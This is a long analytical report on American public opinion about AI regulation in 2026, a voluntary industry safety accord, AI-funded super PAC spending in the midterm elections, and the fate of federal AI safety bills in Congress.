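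Two other polls also found majorities for regulation. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), published on 2 October, reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris survey in which 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" probably raised support, since a real agency would answer to a president from one party. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters, taken just after the accord, in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation.

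Trump's main argument against new rules, competition with China, has public support too. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 69% of Quinnipiac's respondents agreed that it is important to stay ahead of China, but that it was unclear how they would rank this against safety. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll published a week earlier, 73% of adults said developing AI safely and responsibly mattered more to them than keeping the US ahead of other countries, while 23% said the opposite, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026).

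### When a voluntary scheme is one of the options

None of these questions included a voluntary arrangement as an alternative to a law, and no published poll appears to mention the accord by name. The closest evidence is a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which advocates safety rules for advanced AI. The institute conducted it on 10 and 11 June 2026, a week after Trump signed his executive order on early access to new models.

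AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports that voters preferred required review of AI models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. The poll described voluntary review as letting each company decide whether federal officials tested its most powerful models before launch, and required review as making companies submit them for testing. Majorities of Democrats (70%), independents (62%) and Republicans (62%) chose required review. Voters under 35 were less sure, and only half chose it.

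In another question, voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. These options differed more sharply than a law and the accord do. In the company-led option, "the companies themselves" would judge whether they met their own standards, whereas the accord provides for an outside auditor. The description of voluntary review also left out how many companies would take part, which mattered a great deal in the environmental experiments. Voluntary review might have won more than 22% if voters had read that every leading developer had agreed to it.

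The 38-point lead for government is also surprisingly large compared with the result of Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, in which people preferred government to technology firms by only about 3 points. Participants in that experiment saw no arguments about who should write the rules, whereas the institute's respondents first read that the risks "could affect the public and national security" and then considered the question on its own. Perhaps people care little about who writes the rules until somebody points out that companies would be assessing their own conduct.

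### How wording changes the answer

For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support ranged from 59% for national security testing to 78% for mandatory standards when the alternative was no regulation. A clear majority supported oversight every time, so the wording affected only the size of the majority.

Opinion on a ban was much less stable. When the only alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a temporary ban on building more powerful AI systems, but only 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory guardrails. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each truthfully quote one of these results.

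People agree most readily when a question mentions no drawback, objection or alternative. In the institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. 84% agreed with a statement that first asserted "a serious risk of losing control" and then said Congress should ensure somebody addresses it. Respondents couldn't accept one half of that statement and reject the other. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read. Almost any proposal that mentions "safety" will poll well under these conditions, including proposals that contradict one another.

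The progressive advocacy group Demand Progress' *AI Safety Toplines* (2025) contains a clearer example of a loaded question. In that poll, 76% of adults thought companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before releasing them. Nobody knows how to prove this for a frontier model, so a law that took the phrase literally might stop all releases. In the published list, the question also comes straight after one about AI helping to develop weapons or blackmailing users.

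Advocates' funding alone doesn't explain the high support for rules. Quinnipiac mentioned slower development in its question and still found 86% support, more than the AI Policy Institute found for required review. A bigger problem is how campaigners select results. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) gathers favourable findings from several pollsters, such as a September 2024 YouGov survey in which 72% wanted more regulation of the AI industry, 15 points more than a year before. Each finding may be accurate, but readers can't tell what the compilers left out.

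Sampling also affects poll results. The AI Policy Institute recruited from online panels that anyone can volunteer for, then weighted the answers to match the electorate. AP-NORC draws its panel at random from the population, so its respondents are less likely to be mostly people who like taking surveys.

### Trust in companies and in government

In the Quinnipiac poll, 3% of respondents had a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, 21% had some, 29% had "not so much" and 45% had none. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of adults worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

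Neither question asked whether companies can regulate themselves, and a person who distrusts Sam Altman might still accept a promise checked by an independent auditor. But Trump defended the accord by vouching for the executives as "outstanding people", an argument that, on these figures, about three-quarters of the public was inclined to reject. Talking about the auditors would be a better way to defend the accord.

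Many Americans who distrust AI companies don't trust the government with AI either. A Fox News survey found that 63% of registered voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share barely changed since 2023. Another Fox News poll found that eight in ten voters wanted a careful approach to AI, but that voters agreed little about who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

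Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that Democrats have become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. The change of president probably explains much of this. The shift puts Democratic politicians in an awkward position, since a new federal law would give more power over AI to an administration their voters dislike.

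### Differences between the parties' voters

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans are. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll for The Economist from 18 to 21 September, Democrats were almost twice as likely as Republicans to consider AI's risks very serious. The parties are closer when respondents are asked to weigh safety against innovation, as in *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September for an unnamed sponsor.

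| Opinion | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September) | 76% | not given | 54% |
| AI's risks are very serious (YouGov, September) | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly (Reuters/Ipsos, October) | 80% | not given | 61% |
| Safety reviews should be required, not voluntary (AI Policy Institute, June) | 70% | 62% | 62% |
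| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*, September) | 80% | 77% | 73% |

The partisan gap is 19 points on stricter regulation but only 8 on required reviews. Some Republicans may dislike the word "regulation" more than a specific test, but this is a guess, because the two polls had different samples and took place four months apart. In May, Fox News (2026) found a similarly small gap on prioritising protection of the public interest, with 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans in favour.

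In one question, the AI Policy Institute told respondents that the federal government "has been working with major AI companies" to test models for national security risks, which the Trump administration was already doing. Republicans were more supportive than Democrats, by 65% to 56%. On required review, Democrats were ahead by 8 points. Each party gap in this survey is roughly as large as the sampling error, but the 17-point swing between the two questions is probably too large to be chance. Voters seem to have been reacting to whose government would do the testing. However, Republicans also supported export controls and other security measures more than Democrats did, so the mention of bioweapons and cyberattacks could have had the same effect.

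### Which party people trust on AI

Neither party has a clear lead in public trust on AI. In an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), 23% said the Democrats would do a better job of handling AI, 21% said the Republicans, 39% said neither, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Only about half of people who identify with a party thought their own side was better equipped, and roughly three in ten said neither was. NBC News had also found in March that voters didn't trust either party to handle AI (Smith, 2026, *Poll*).

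Other pollsters found a Democratic lead, but they did not offer "neither" as an answer. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), released on the day of the accord, counted "no difference" only when registered voters volunteered it. In April, Fox News (2026) had asked registered voters to choose between the two parties.

| Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Other answers |
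|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, adults | 23% | 21% | 39% neither, nearly 20% both equally |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, registered voters | 42% | 29% | 13% no difference, 16% no opinion |
| Fox News, registered voters | 51% | 46% | Hardly any |

The Democrats' 13-point lead in the Quinnipiac poll may have little to do with AI. The same voters preferred a Democratic House of Representatives by 12 points, so many of them may simply have named the party they planned to vote for. On AI, 16% of voters had no opinion, compared with 4% to 6% on each of the other six issues.

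### How much AI matters to voters

In September, pollsters gave 1,502 registered voters a list of 13 issues, and AI came last among those they said they cared about (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). A new organisation launched by Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had called for a pacing pact, commissioned the poll. The organisation had good reason to hope for a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has long warned of AI's dangers, said that AI was not most Americans' top concern and shouldn't be, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

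In the Quinnipiac poll of voters, by contrast, 71% preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. The two results are compatible, because a question about a single issue lets people state a preference without weighing it against other issues. Candidates also differ on prices, health care and immigration, so a voter who wants stricter guardrails may still vote for a candidate who opposes them.

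A ranking of issues could also understate AI's importance by listing it separately from the economy. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84% of registered voters considered AI a threat to American workers, compared with 73% for large corporations and 60% for illegal immigration. Someone who names jobs as their main concern may be thinking partly of AI. But a bill on safety tests for frontier models wouldn't protect a truck driver from being replaced by a machine, so concern about jobs doesn't necessarily help the laws that compete with voluntary commitments.

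### Before and after the accord

Quinnipiac and AP-NORC finished their interviews before the signing, so they couldn't measure how people reacted to the accord. Some later news stories may give the impression that they did. In December, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cited Quinnipiac figures showing 91% support for guardrails and 74% distrust of AI company leaders. Both figures match the September poll, so they apparently reflect opinion before the accord.

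The clearest repeated question comes from Navigator Research, a progressive polling group. *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably between 1 and 5 October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. Net favourability rose by 10 points over the period in which Trump and the companies announced the accord.

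This is consistent with the accord having reassured people, but the evidence is thin. If Navigator interviewed about 1,000 people each time, sampling error could account for a change of up to about 8 points. The question was also about AI in general. People may like AI more because it helped them at work, and they may still want it regulated by law.

Trump's ratings on AI show no sign that the accord helped him. The last column of this table leaves out people without an opinion, because some pollsters recorded many more of them than other pollsters did.

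| Poll | Approve | Disapprove | Approval among those with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI*, likely voters, 15–16 September | 19% | 52% | 27% |
| AP-NORC, adults, 24–28 September | 31% | 67% | 32% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters, November | 26% | 56% | 32% |

The three samples differ, so a small change could be hidden in these figures. A large one probably would have shown.

The October Reuters/Ipsos poll ran for six days and ended on 5 October, so interviews began the day after the signing. 商傳媒 reported that 57% of registered voters, and a third of Republicans, said the Trump administration wasn't taking AI's risks seriously enough or at all. 54% said the same of Congress. The accord hadn't satisfied most voters, but without earlier results for the same question, nobody can tell whether it had satisfied some of them.

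The main problem is that too much happened at once, which better-timed polls would not solve. OpenAI halted a model the day before the accord, and on the day of the accord Senator Schatz attacked self-policing while Trump praised it. If Trump's frame had reassured 5% of voters and Schatz's had alarmed another 5%, average opinion would not have moved, even though both frames had influenced voters. Pollsters also rarely know who heard which message.

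A pollster could learn more by interviewing the same people twice and asking what they had heard about the accord, and from whom. In the summer of 2026, researchers asked Americans whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *AI W38 Topline*, 2026). Repeating that question would measure demand for a law more directly than asking whether people like AI. But people who had heard of the accord would still differ from those who hadn't, for instance by following politics more closely. Only an experiment that assigns messages at random can remove such differences.

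### How much room a frame has

Because 86% of the public already favours required safety standards, politicians who argue that voluntary promises prove the need for a law have few people left to persuade. Those who argue that the promises make a law unnecessary could persuade more people, but they would need to persuade a great many to overturn the majority. In the environmental experiments, strong pledges lowered average support for a law by up to 21 points on a 100-point scale. Points on that scale aren't percentages of voters, but if support for AI safety standards fell by 21 percentage points from 86%, about two-thirds of the public would still be in favour. Opinion on AI is probably too one-sided for political swings as large as those in Malhotra's simulations.

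Frames may have more influence over Republicans' view of Trump's record. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of Republicans approved of his performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% weren't sure. While 73% put safety before innovation, only 28% thought Trump did. The accord let him present himself as the president who had made AI companies accept safety controls. If undecided Republicans believe this, they may see less need for Congress to act.

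Voters are also less settled on what a law should contain. The AI Policy Institute found that 20% of likely voters would let states make their own AI rules, 16% would forbid them to, and 50% would allow state rules "until Congress passes federal legislation". The institute added the 50% to the 20% and reported that 70% wanted states to keep some authority. Supporters of federal preemption could just as fairly add the 50% to the 16% and say that two-thirds would accept a federal law that displaced state rules. Many of the 50% have probably never considered what a federal law would replace state rules with, and they may first hear of the bill from a politician describing it.

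## What politicians gain or risk in elections

Most American voters want rules for AI, but few choose a candidate based on that issue. A politician who takes a stand on voluntary commitments is therefore often speaking to donors, party leaders and the president as well as to voters. In 2026, two networks of political groups, each with ties to a leading AI company, spent tens of millions of dollars supporting some candidates and attacking others.

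### What each frame offers a politician

The political scientist David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that the desire for re-election explains much of what members of Congress do. Members advertise their names, claim credit for benefits such as a new bridge, and take positions, which means announcing a stance to win approval, whether or not a law follows. Voters can seldom tell which of 535 members made a bill pass or fail, but they can easily find out what their own senator said about it. A senator who demands mandatory AI safety tests may therefore gain almost as much from a bill that fails as from one that passes.

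Presidents can claim credit for voluntary commitments more easily than for laws, because an agreement with companies needs no votes in Congress. Biden and Trump could each announce a result on the day the companies signed.

Politicians also try to escape blame. R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains of the same size, so politicians often put avoiding blame ahead of winning credit. After an AI disaster, journalists and opponents would look up what everyone had said about the companies' promises. The likely consequences differ by position:

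| Position | If no disaster happens | If a disaster happens |
|---|---|---|
| The promises are enough | Credit for sparing companies needless rules | Blame for trusting the companies |
| The promises are a first step | Credit for making a start | Can say that more was always planned |
| A law is needed, but none passes | Few voters remember the warning | Can blame whoever stopped the bill |
| A law is needed, and one passes | Possible blame for its costs | Credit for acting, but blame if the law failed |

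Demanding a law that never passes is about the safest position in the table, and vouching for the companies is the riskiest. This may help explain why so few politicians have said outright that promises are enough. Trump has less to fear than most because he can't run for a third term. If a disaster discredited the accord, voters could only punish other Republicans.

Politicians risk little by attacking large technology firms, since most of the public already distrusts the people who run AI companies. A candidate can accuse the companies of putting profit first without knowing what a safety test involves. Donor money is a more complicated incentive because wealthy donors now reward both support for strict rules and opposition to them. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade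 group, as saying that spending by groups on both sides is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians".

Republicans who have built their campaigns around Trump can't easily call his accord inadequate. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* found that he appeared in nearly two-thirds of Republican advertising for federal races, almost always favourably. Senator Hawley has criticised Trump's approach as too weak, but he doesn't face voters again until 2030, after Trump's term ends.

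Ambition for higher office can push a politician to support or oppose AI safety legislation. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California and a likely presidential candidate, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, saying that it was too broad and might stifle innovation. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Newsom signed two bills on outside assessment and auditing of AI in September 2026. He may have been thinking of Democratic primary voters, who had grown more worried about AI. But the new bills lacked the vetoed bill's "kill switch" requirement, so he could have applied the same standard both times.

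### Telling conviction from calculation

Politicians who sincerely believe that voluntary commitments are too weak probably said so before the idea was popular, and will probably keep saying so when it loses them donations or a president's goodwill. They are also likely to do work that voters never see, such as negotiating definitions in committee. Politicians who take the position only for political gain will probably drop the subject once it no longer helps them politically.

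It is usually hard to tell whether a politician supports an AI safety law out of concern for safety or to win votes, because most voters want a law. Alex Bores, a Democrat in the New York State Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* (Janssen, 2026) reports that 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill in a June 2025 poll. Bores and his Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, later cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, to match California's law. A politician who cared about safety might accept a weaker law to get any law at all, and one who wanted a signed bill to campaign on would make the same concession.

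Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's legislature, kept fighting for an AI transparency bill after the White House pressed him to drop it, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Defying a president of his own party looked politically risky at the time but turned out to be a reasonable choice. He made his defiance part of his campaign for the state Senate, attacked "tech oligarch" money, and won his race in June.

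It is hard to tell whether politicians who want AI companies to regulate themselves are acting from belief or self-interest. Holding an unpopular view like this one would be the clearest sign of conviction, but these politicians also have Trump's approval and the support of some very rich donors.

### Who paid for the campaigns

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, political groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The two main networks each have one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

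| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a single national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, with state laws kept until federal rules are robust |
| Known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna, $25 million by June | Anthropic, $20 million; its chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million; others who haven't disclosed their names |

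The table combines figures from Janssen, Stan (2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*), Sledge (2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*) and Wieder (*'I got crushed'*). Both companies say they are independent of the groups. Sledge reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a non-profit linked to Public First on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

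Two of the 2026 accord's six corporate signatories, Brockman and Amodei, had funded opposite sides of the debate over what the law should be. Neither side openly argues for having no law. A spokesperson for Leading the Future told Janssen that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong". The networks disagree mainly about federal preemption and how strict the rules should be.

AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to technology writer Molly White's tracker, which Stan cites. The two main networks spent $50.7 million in super PAC money on the primaries. Sledge found from federal filings that by late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races. The networks had become much more cautious after a primary in Manhattan.

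### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, before Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, Leading the Future announced that it would try to keep Bores out of Congress. Bores was running in New York's 12th District, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. Democrats make up two-thirds of the district's registered voters, so the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 would in effect choose Nadler's successor.

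The field of nearly a dozen candidates included Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican lawyer known for attacking Trump. Bores's main rival was Micah Lasher, another Assembly member. *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Lasher had worked for Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg and had endorsements from both.

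Leading the Future's Democratic arm, Think Big, began with a nearly $120,000 ad in December and followed it with a $326,000 ad about immigration in January. Bores had once worked for the data company Palantir, which had a contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), and the January ad accused him of making money from technology for deportations. Bores said he had never worked on that contract, and his lawyers demanded that Think Big stop. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) pointed out that a Palantir co-founder was reportedly a major donor to Leading the Future. The group replied that his money had gone to its Republican arm.

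Later ads attacked Bores over his backers. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud, had funded a super PAC that spent $100,000 to help Bores in 2022. According to Wieder, one ad included the line "Is that really who should be shaping AI safety for our kids?" The question presupposes that someone should be shaping AI safety. In an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a supporter argued that Leading the Future avoided raising its real objection to him because its position was so unpopular. This reading is partisan but consistent with the ads. However, Josh Vlasto, who speaks for the group, did tell reporters that Bores's bill would hand oversight of AI to "Albany bureaucrats".

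Public First and its allies centred their case for Bores on AI. The narrator of one of their ads said that Bores had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" as a computer engineer and had written the RAISE Act in response. Another group, Dream NYC, spent more than $1.7 million supporting him. Its two biggest donors work on AI safety, one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI. By June the advertising was so heavy that three of the five commercials in one break during a televised debate were about Bores, Fortune (2026) reported.

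Reporters give different totals because they count different groups. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Rogelberg counts $19 million from all the AI safety groups. Bloomberg also put $10 million behind Lasher, Bores's main rival. By these figures, outsiders spent about $19 million for Bores and about $18 million against him or for Lasher, so money alone doesn't explain the result.

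Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, about 5,000 votes behind, according to The Information. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a halt to new data centres. He promised to pursue the same AI regulation as Bores, and in his victory speech he told the two AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

The attacks' effect on the race is hard to determine. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash had lifted him close to a seat. But he was polling that low seven months before the vote, when few people could have named any of the Assembly members in the race, and Public First's ads also made him better known. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* reports that earlier in the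 campaign, when the super PACs had spent $2.55 million, the two sides showed reporters contradictory polls, each appearing to show that its own side's ads were working.

Voters also couldn't use the race to choose between a law and voluntary promises, because both leading candidates had backed the same law and the group that opposed it talked about deportations and Bankman-Fried. The race would have been a better test if a candidate had defended self-regulation to those voters.

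Bores's campaign thought the attacks were meant as a warning to other politicians. Alyssa Cass, who worked on its communications, said that Leading the Future wanted Congress to learn that "the cost of trying to regulate the AI oligarchs is complete political destruction". The attacks don't seem to have deterred politicians who already favoured a law. Bores went on to campaign for a pacing pact among AI companies, and senators from both parties were drafting safety bills by September. But such a threat would work mainly on legislators who had never said much about AI, and nobody outside their offices would know if one of them decided not to sponsor a bill.

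### How candidates with AI backing fared in November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and in close races most Republicans backed by either side of the AI industry lost, according to a Fortune count cited by Stan. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) is the main source for the results below.

| Race | What AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
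| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1–4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), from groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R), from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in the primary, from Public First | Marques lost |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R), from Alliance for a Better Future | Collins lost |
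| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, from Leading the Future; $612,000 against her later, from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary, from Public First | Ricketts won |

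Public First called the election a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, which somewhat overstates the results. The group won its fight in Colorado, but the Republican it backed in Alabama also lost, and Graham, Rogers and Collins were all running in a year when voters were turning against Trump's party. Showing that AI money hurt a candidate would require comparing Republicans who received it with similar Republicans who didn't.

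Counting wins is a misleading way to measure a super PAC's influence. The clearest example in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) is Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which the AI groups modelled themselves. Fairshake boasted a success rate of about 92%, but it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future, one of those AI groups, spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, where a donation can win a future legislator's gratitude but can hardly change the result. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

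Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) concluded that the members of Congress keenest on AI were the most likely to lose their seats. The magazine had scored every member from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost (87%) were boosters. But the article doesn't give the share of boosters among the House Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also near 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other House Republicans. Members who lose tend to come from closely divided districts, so these members' views on AI may have had little to do with their defeats.

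### What the advertisements were about

Wieder found that both AI super PAC networks generally kept AI out of their ads, with the Bores race as the main exception. An ad for Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican supported by the Anthropic-backed network, quoted Trump saying that she "will never let you down". One for the Oregon Democrat Val Hoyle praised her for standing up to drug companies. In Texas, AI-linked groups such as Defending Our Values PAC had spent more than $2.8 million on at least seven candidates by April, and The Texas Tribune (2026) noted that their ads didn't mention AI.

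Voters who saw such an ad learned nothing about the candidate's view of voluntary commitments, but the candidate knew who had paid for it. The spending could therefore influence what a member of Congress does about AI even if it changed no voter's mind about the issue.

Candidates' own ads about AI focused mostly on data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI models and use a great deal of electricity. MPR News (2026) reported that NPR counted a handful of ads mentioning them in January, 62 in June, more than 110 in July and about 164 in August. Democrats ran 127 such ads and Republicans 67. One ad in Texas opened with somebody typing "Why is my electric bill going up?" into a chatbot, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Sherrod Brown, trying to return to the Senate from Ohio, spent $2.4 million on data-centre ads, more than any other advertiser in AdImpact's *2026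 ad messaging snapshot*. Republicans used the same attack where they could. Tom Tiffany, running for governor of Wisconsin, called his Democratic opponent "Data center David Crowley".

By election day, Democratic campaigns and their allies had spent $140 million on ads against data centres, Newsweek reports. That is more than the $79 million that all the AI super PACs spent in total, across all subjects.

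In her South Carolina campaign, for example, Annie Andrews nicknamed her opponent "Data Center Darline" and accused Graham of caring more about Trump's data centre than about the cost of living. Her ads attacked a politician for being too close to the AI industry, much as Senator Schatz and others do when they say companies can't regulate themselves. But the harm the ads described was higher bills, which safety tests and outside audits wouldn't lower.

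### Whether AI was a major issue

Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, said that AI was "one of the top issues — if not the top issue" when he talked to voters at home. But he was leading a push for a House committee on AI, so he had a reason to stress its importance, and people who approach a congressman about AI aren't a random sample of voters. By contrast, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) write in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was "rarely the headline issue" on the campaign trail, although they expect the election results to matter a great deal for the industry.

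Most of the evidence favours Klaassen, Klonick and Smith. At the start of October, Wesleyan Media Project (2026) found that candidates for Congress talked most about the cost of living and taxes in their ads. Rogelberg reports that AI rose in importance more than any other issue in a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, but still ranked 29th of 39. In July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

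Foster's claim looks stronger if data centres count as AI. Newsweek lists them among the most discussed topics of the campaign, alongside Trump, affordability and corruption. Stan reports that voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on election day. These votes are unusually direct evidence because people were deciding on data centres rather than a candidate with many other views. The result is hard to dismiss, although the measures probably appeared mostly in places where residents were already angry, so the same margin wouldn't hold everywhere.

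Voters' anger about data centres doesn't necessarily mean they want AI safety laws. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes candidates combining data centres, electricity prices and the cost of living into one story, which then drew on wider fears that AI will take people's jobs. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant who works on AI, told Newsweek that the election was about "costs and corruption". A voter could be furious about a power bill and have no opinion on whether frontier developers should hire outside auditors. Exit polls can separate these motives only if they offer safety, data centres and jobs as different answers.

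The parties in Congress differ much more on data centres than on safety. In Newsweek's scores, which run from 1 (most sceptical of AI) to 5 (most enthusiastic), Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, while the two parties were close on safety and regulation. Democrats could therefore distinguish themselves from Republicans much more easily on data centres than on safety.

Before the election, Republicans responded to the pressure over data centres by proposing the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have stopped power companies from charging households and small businesses for grid upgrades that data centres need. Its sponsor was Jon Husted, the Ohio senator whom Brown was attacking on the issue. The bill failed, and Husted lost his seat.

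## What happened to AI safety bills in Congress

Congress passed no comprehensive AI safety law between July 2023, when the first companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and early December 2026. Politicians who praised those commitments may have contributed to this. But most bills in Congress fail, and AI bills also faced a hostile president and a long fight over state laws. An accord signed on 29 September 2026 can't explain why bills stalled before then.

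### From the first promises to the end of 2025

Senator Young predicted in July 2023 that AI legislation would come out of the Senate within six months, which proved far too optimistic. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), John Thune and Amy Klobuchar got a bill on AI innovation and accountability through committee in the Congress that ended in January 2025, but it went no further. Another bill from that Congress, the U.S. Senate's *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have created the office within the Commerce Department. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which never advanced it.

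In September 2025 Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill that would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up compulsory testing of the most powerful models for dangerous behaviour. Companies that didn't comply would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The Senate sent this bill to the Commerce Committee too, on 29 September. Exactly a year later, when Trump signed the accord, the bill's sponsors were still asking for a vote.

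The 2023 commitments could have contributed to the delay. The companies had said they would keep their promises until regulation arrived, so a legislator could treat the promises as a stopgap and feel no hurry to pass a law. But Congress was slow on most things. Solender notes that it had been years since Congress passed several major bipartisan laws, so the lack of an AI law needs no special explanation.

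### The House drafts of summer 2026

The most detailed House proposal began as *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft published in June by the office of Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, the legislation would require developers to publish a safety report before deploying a new frontier model. Private auditors licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would look for critical safety incidents, and each violation could cost a developer $1 million. Critics in the industry objected to the legislation's "aggressive auditing regime".

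In September six executives promised to hire outside auditors under the accord. This roughly fits the pattern of forestalling, in which legislators propose a costly measure and companies then volunteer a milder version. Under the accord, auditors need no licence and companies face no fine for ignoring them. But the companies might have made the same promise if they had just accepted that audits were coming, and they may not be the ones that criticized the House proposal.

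The draft's first political trouble came from Democrats. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported on 10 June that a leading House Democrat had undercut it, and that the party was split between compromise and much broader rules. A panel of House Democrats was already considering which AI policies to take up if the party won the House in November. Democrats who expected to win had good reason to wait for a stronger bill, regardless of what the companies had promised.

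Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then took up the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The name stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. Large frontier developers would have to publish safety frameworks that covered, among other things, whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July text, picks out several other provisions:

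- Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, where the June draft had allowed 15 days.
- Three of the four events that count as such an incident involve no actual harm, so the rule would catch some near misses.
- The government would keep a public register of large frontier developers.
- Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the AI auditors were still independent of the companies they audit.

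The commentary's main criticism is that the government would see a great deal but could act only on large events.

Safety frameworks began as the companies' own policies, and this part of the FRONTIER Act would write them into law. Biden and others had hoped for this kind of legislation when they called the voluntary commitments a first step. Trahan said that her bill, too, should "just be the start". The bill would also displace state laws on AI development for three years, which made it unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats.

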